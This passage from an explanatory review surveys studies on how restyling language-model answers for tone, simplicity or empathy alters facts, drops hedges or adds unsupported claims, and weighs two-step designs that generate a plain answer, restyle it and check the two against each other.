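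However, the same input can still produce different content. Wang and colleagues average the activations over the tokens that each version generates. If the adapter makes the model leave out a difficult point or explain something differently, that change can become part of the vector. Their mathematical model treats such differences as noise that varies from one input to the next, but an adapter trained on simple answers could leave out difficult points almost every time.

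Unlike Izawa and colleagues, they measured something close to factual accuracy. GPT-4.1 rated the scientific accuracy and difficulty of answers to 100 everyday questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares Causal-Steer, which steers a model's activations, with CLMI, which blends the parameters of fine-tuned versions of a model.

| Model and method | Accuracy, complex answers | Accuracy, simple answers | Difficulty, simple answers |
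|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Causal-Steer | 8.59 | 6.85 | 2.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CLMI | 7.60 | 7.64 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Causal-Steer | 7.44 | 4.06 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLMI | 8.15 | 7.26 | 2.96 |

With Causal-Steer, simple answers were much less accurate than complex ones, especially in Llama. CLMI's simple answers were more accurate, but they were also less simple and only about 100 tokens long, compared with about 500 for the other methods. Shorter answers leave less room for mistakes. Llama's simple answers with Causal-Steer also scored only 6.58 for fluency, so some of the text may have been incoherent.

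This comparison has no unsteered score, so it can't show how much the steering reduced accuracy. GPT-4.1 also gave each answer a single overall rating instead of checking each claim, so it may have marked down a simple explanation for leaving out detail as well as for saying something false.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows a fact changing with the style. Asked whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time, the model answered in its simple style that they "do not directly change spacetime". At a medium level, it answered that strong fields can slightly bend spacetime, which is what general relativity predicts. The full version of the simple answer later contradicts itself with the statement that electromagnetic energy does curve spacetime. Wang and colleagues present the example as a smooth change from accessible to technical language.

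They make a stronger claim about formality, reporting that Causal-Steer changed it while achieving the highest scores for relevance and scientific accuracy. But the formality test measured relevance, fluency, formality and whether the tone was appropriate, not scientific accuracy.

They also applied a formality vector made from English text to answers in German. Asked whether there would be another financial crisis, the model in its informal style began by saying it was hard to predict the next big *Finanzspielzeug*, or "financial toy". The tone was more playful, but "toy" had replaced the word for "crisis".

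## Is it safer to write the answer first and restyle it afterwards?

Developers who can't cleanly separate style from truth inside a network can still handle them one at a time. In a *two-step design*, a model writes a plain answer, and a checker tests it against the source or other evidence. A second pass then changes the style, and a checker compares the two versions. Template rewriting was a forerunner of this design. StyliTruth's two-pass variant added style first and truth second.

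The museum's model might first write, "Admission costs 12 euros. Dogs are not allowed." The second pass could turn this into "Hello! Tickets are 12 euros, and I'm afraid we can't admit dogs." The checker then looks for those two facts and counts any other factual claim as an addition.

*RoleMRC* (2025), a role-play benchmark, includes an instruction for restyling an existing answer. The model must put a "naive answer" into a character's voice, repeating everything in it, including any refusal, and adding no new content. But the model must also start with a narration in parentheses, which is new content.

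### What the plain answer gives the checker

Even when the model has no source, a checker can find omissions by comparing the restyled version with the facts in the plain answer. This second check only has to test whether the restyled version is faithful to the plain one, which is usually easier than testing whether it is true.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much a reference text helps language-model judges find unsupported claims. The three judges tested had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source, not far above guessing, and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for a missing source.

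In one example, an assistant replied that its documents didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the documents, the same judge pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

The reference has to be the text the reply was made from. On news summaries, a judge given a different correct summary instead of the article did no better than a judge given no reference. A museum should therefore compare each restyled reply with the plain draft it came from, not with a stock answer to the same question.

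If models do every step, this design needs four calls instead of one, to answer, check, restyle and check again. The reader also has to wait for the last check, whereas a single-pass system can display words as it writes them. Restyling can introduce new errors too.

### How often does restyling change the facts?

The closest test of restyling a finished answer comes from medicine. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) took 163 replies that physicians had sent to patients after prostate surgery and had four models make them more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the originals and the rewrites into medical facts and checked the facts from each version against the text of the other. The originals contained 934 facts, or about six per reply.

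Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped or changed 8.5% of the original facts when it rewrote the replies, and 9.5% of the facts in its rewrites had no support in the originals. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B, these figures were 20% to 22% and 21% to 25%, respectively. Gemini may have had an advantage because it also checked the rewrites.

The checker was too strict. People who re-examined the facts it had flagged in Llama's replies confirmed only 139 of 191 losses and 219 of 262 additions. That lowers Llama's rates to about 15% for losses and 18% for additions, assuming the checker missed nothing.

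Two urologists found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of Llama's 163 replies. The most common problem was a recommendation for follow-up care that the physician hadn't made (13 cases), followed by speculation and factual errors (11).

Stronger requests for empathy made additions more common. When the instruction to Gemini changed from "empathic" to "extreme empathic", the share of supported facts in its replies fell from 91% to 78%, while the share of original facts it kept stayed about the same. The three smaller models also produced a lower share of supported facts when the original was short, apparently because they tried to fill it out. In Mistral's rewrites, 65% of the facts were supported when the original was short and 88% when it was long.

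Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often a claim became more or less certain when rewritten, which Luo and colleagues' counts don't show. They had models rewrite single sentences, and GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. The table shows how often certainty rose or fell when models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy or paraphrased radiology reports.

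| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | Radiology: stronger | Radiology: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

These are high rates for fairly recent models, but they include slight shifts that many readers wouldn't notice. Human raters agreed only weakly about which sentences sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues also chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained hedges. In whole radiology reports, a less thoroughly tested version of the method found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Newspaper style accounts for part of the shift, since 24% of human-written news versions also changed the certainty.

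A summary can also overstate a finding by dropping its limits. One trial found that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Among summaries of medical abstracts, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drew a broader conclusion that the abstract had avoided, compared with 26% of ChatGPT-4.5's, 48% of ChatGPT-4o's and 71% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

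Their definition is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few patients would find misleading. Still, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles, so the broad conclusions aren't just a normal result of summarising. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

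Studies in which doctors look for harmful mistakes report lower rates. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026), physicians judged 10.5% of the simplified reports potentially misleading. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (2026) found one invented inference in 60 patient-friendly heart-scan reports. It wrongly suggested that a patient needed a pacemaker. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

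Models can even do better than people. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. The best system of 2023 scored higher than experts' versions for completeness and faithfulness, but an earlier version of the paper warns that systems could still add large, convincing fabrications when rewriting a single line.

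When a model explains something for a new audience, its typical error seems to be adding information. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four models clarified citizens' contributions to a public consultation. Of the errors in a human-corrected sample, 72% were analysis or conclusions that the citizen hadn't expressed, even though the prompt forbade additions. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) also found that additions were the main error when models simplified texts between English and French. One rewrite of a passage about monitoring a baby's heartbeat added that the test takes place when the mother arrives in the delivery room.

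Some additions help the reader, though. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026) found unsupported content in 40.6% of human-written plain-language summaries of cancer research and 9.6% of model-written scientific summaries. The texts came from different collections, and the human writers had probably added explanations for lay readers. A count of unsupported claims includes both useful definitions and invented treatments.

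### From one fact to a whole answer

A small error rate per fact can become a large one per answer. If each fact has a 1% chance of changing, an answer with 20 facts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one altered fact.

If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the alterations, the risk per fact falls to 0.2%, and the share of answers with an altered fact becomes 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.

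| Alterations repaired | Remaining risk per fact | Answers with at least one altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

This assumes that an error in one fact doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Real errors probably cluster, as when a model misreads a sentence containing three doses. For the same error rate per fact, fewer answers then contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

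The 1% is also optimistic for some models. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss rate of 8.5%, about 41% of six-fact replies would have at least one fact missing or changed. Repairing 80% of the losses would reduce this to about 10%. Developers also can't count on repairing 80%, because Claude Sonnet 5 caught only half of the bad notes in Kwon's small test of lost hedges.

### Does the extra step help?

Luo and colleagues compared editing a physician's reply with generating one from the patient's question alone. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14 questions that needed no patient records. The "refined" prompt added explicit limits on what the model could change.

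| Method | Physician's facts kept | Facts supported by the physician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, refined prompt | 99% | 93% |
| Editing, simple prompt | 95% | 89% |
| Generating from the question | 39% | 40% |

Editing looks far safer, but the comparison is unfair because the generating model wasn't given the physician's reply. It could give correct advice and still score badly. A fairer test would use the same facts for both methods and have one produce the styled answer directly.

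Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. Their system removes irrelevant details about the user from a question, such as "I am a high school student", and writes a neutral answer. It then adjusts the presentation for that user and checks that the meaning is the same. Compared with telling a model to adapt its style, this process kept scores for high-school and PhD users closer together while still adapting reading level strongly. This supports settling the content before the style, but the experiment measured differences between users, so it doesn't show that the restyled answers contained fewer errors overall.

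### Locking names, numbers and negations

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions can prevent errors. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid inventing anything and keep the same certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the share of news rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralised medical summaries from 29% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%.

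Reducing randomness isn't reliable either. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models drew broad conclusions less often when their temperature, which controls how varied their word choices are, was set to zero. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that controlling temperature reduced distortion over repeated translations. But Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often when models always chose the most likely word.

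Locks don't rely on the model following instructions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased maths questions, and a program accepted a paraphrase only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original. Otherwise, Gemini tried again. This check would stop the museum's price changing from 12 euros to 10, but it would accept a reply that swapped the adult and student prices. It could also reject "twelve" as a replacement for "12".

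Placeholders like those in Shrivastava and colleagues' system protect facts better, as long as the model doesn't leave them out. But that system had no placeholder for negations, so its restyling model could still have dropped a "not".

Negations are harder to lock because they have many correct wordings. "Dogs are not allowed" and "please leave your dog at home" both state the rule, but only one contains "not". A program could flag every sentence in the plain answer that contains a negation, and a model could then check whether the restyled version still rules out the same thing. None of these studies tested such a lock.

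### Checking in both directions

Checking each fact in the plain answer against the restyled reply finds omissions and distortions, and checking in the other direction finds additions. In Luo and colleagues' test, this two-way check flagged a fact of the right kind in 29 of the 32 replies where urologists had found problems. It did worst on false reassurance, catching half of only a handful of cases. This weakness matters for warm restyling because a sympathetic phrase such as "I'm sure you'll be fine" is also a medical prediction.

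Separate checks can target different errors. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) checks summaries against patient records for changed numbers, events in the wrong order and conditions that can't occur together. It also looks for facts in the record that are missing from the summary, such as three days of antibiotics.

The checker has to handle paraphrase. Kumar and colleagues found that a small entailment model matched a language-model judge on text that stayed close to its source, but had a balanced accuracy of only 52% on summaries, about the same as guessing. Restyled text is paraphrase by design, so a small entailment model may be a poor choice for checking it.

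Asking for evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell by about 14%.

### Trying again or keeping the plain answer

When a passage fails the check, the system can rewrite just that passage, as Dutta and colleagues' catch-n-repair did for podcasts, but the feedback has to be accurate. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to prompts with several requirements. Its first answers met 84% of the requirements. Feedback from a judge without access to the task lowered this to 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%, and an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. A restyling system should therefore tell the rewriter which fact changed, using a checker with access to the plain answer.

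Retrying can't remove errors that the checker misses. Suppose 10% of rewrites contain an error and the checker detects half of them. If the system regenerates every rejected rewrite until one passes, 5 in every 95 accepted rewrites, or about 5.3%, will still contain an error.

Each retry should start from the plain answer instead of the last restyled version, because changes can accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that changes also accumulate in editing tasks such as splitting up a ledger and merging it again. GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3% to 6% of a document's content after two edits and 25% on average after 20. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues,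 2026) found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

If retries fail, the system can send the plain answer. Zhang and colleagues' system does this whenever its check finds a difference in meaning, although their experiment doesn't show how much the fallback contributed. The decision to fall back has to depend on whether the facts are intact. Shrivastava and colleagues' system switched to a backup method only if a reply was malformed, for example empty or cut off. It never switched in 1,200 replies, even though most of the recorded details were missing from them.

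A strict checker will also discard good rewrites. In Luo and colleagues' validation, the checker wrongly reported about 6.5% of Llama's preserved facts as missing. At that rate, a third of faithful six-fact replies would fail. The facts would be safe, but many patients would needlessly get the plain version.

### When the two-step design fails

If the plain answer is wrong, a faithful rewrite will be wrong too. Suppose 5% of plain answers contain an error and restyling adds an error to 4% of answers. If these are independent, 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, of the final answers contain an error. Even perfect restyling would leave errors in 5% of them. Checking the plain answer therefore matters as much as checking the rewrite, and it is harder when the model answers from its own knowledge.

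Some styles require leaving facts out. If a visitor wants a five-word answer, a checker that requires all five museum facts will reject every possible reply. The developer has to decide which facts matter before restyling begins, for instance by having the model write a short plain answer and checking that it includes what the visitor needs. Lay explanations have the reverse problem, because a helpful definition will look like an addition. The checker could compare additions with the original source or a trusted reference instead of rejecting them all. A system that chooses its tone by task could skip restyling for urgent warnings.

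The design also fails when the checker misses the same errors as the rewriter. If both treat "may" as mere politeness, the rewriter will delete it and the checker won't flag the deletion. Self-checking is therefore a weak safeguard. In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had older models such as GPT-4o critique and revise their own medical summaries for different readers, and found only limited gains.

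Using a different model helps less than expected because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. The overlap was greater between models that were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes.

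If two checkers each miss 20% of altered facts and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second misses 60% of the altered facts that the first misses, together they miss 12%. Developers can estimate this overlap by planting known errors in restyled answers, including lost hedges and false reassurance, and counting how many both checkers miss.
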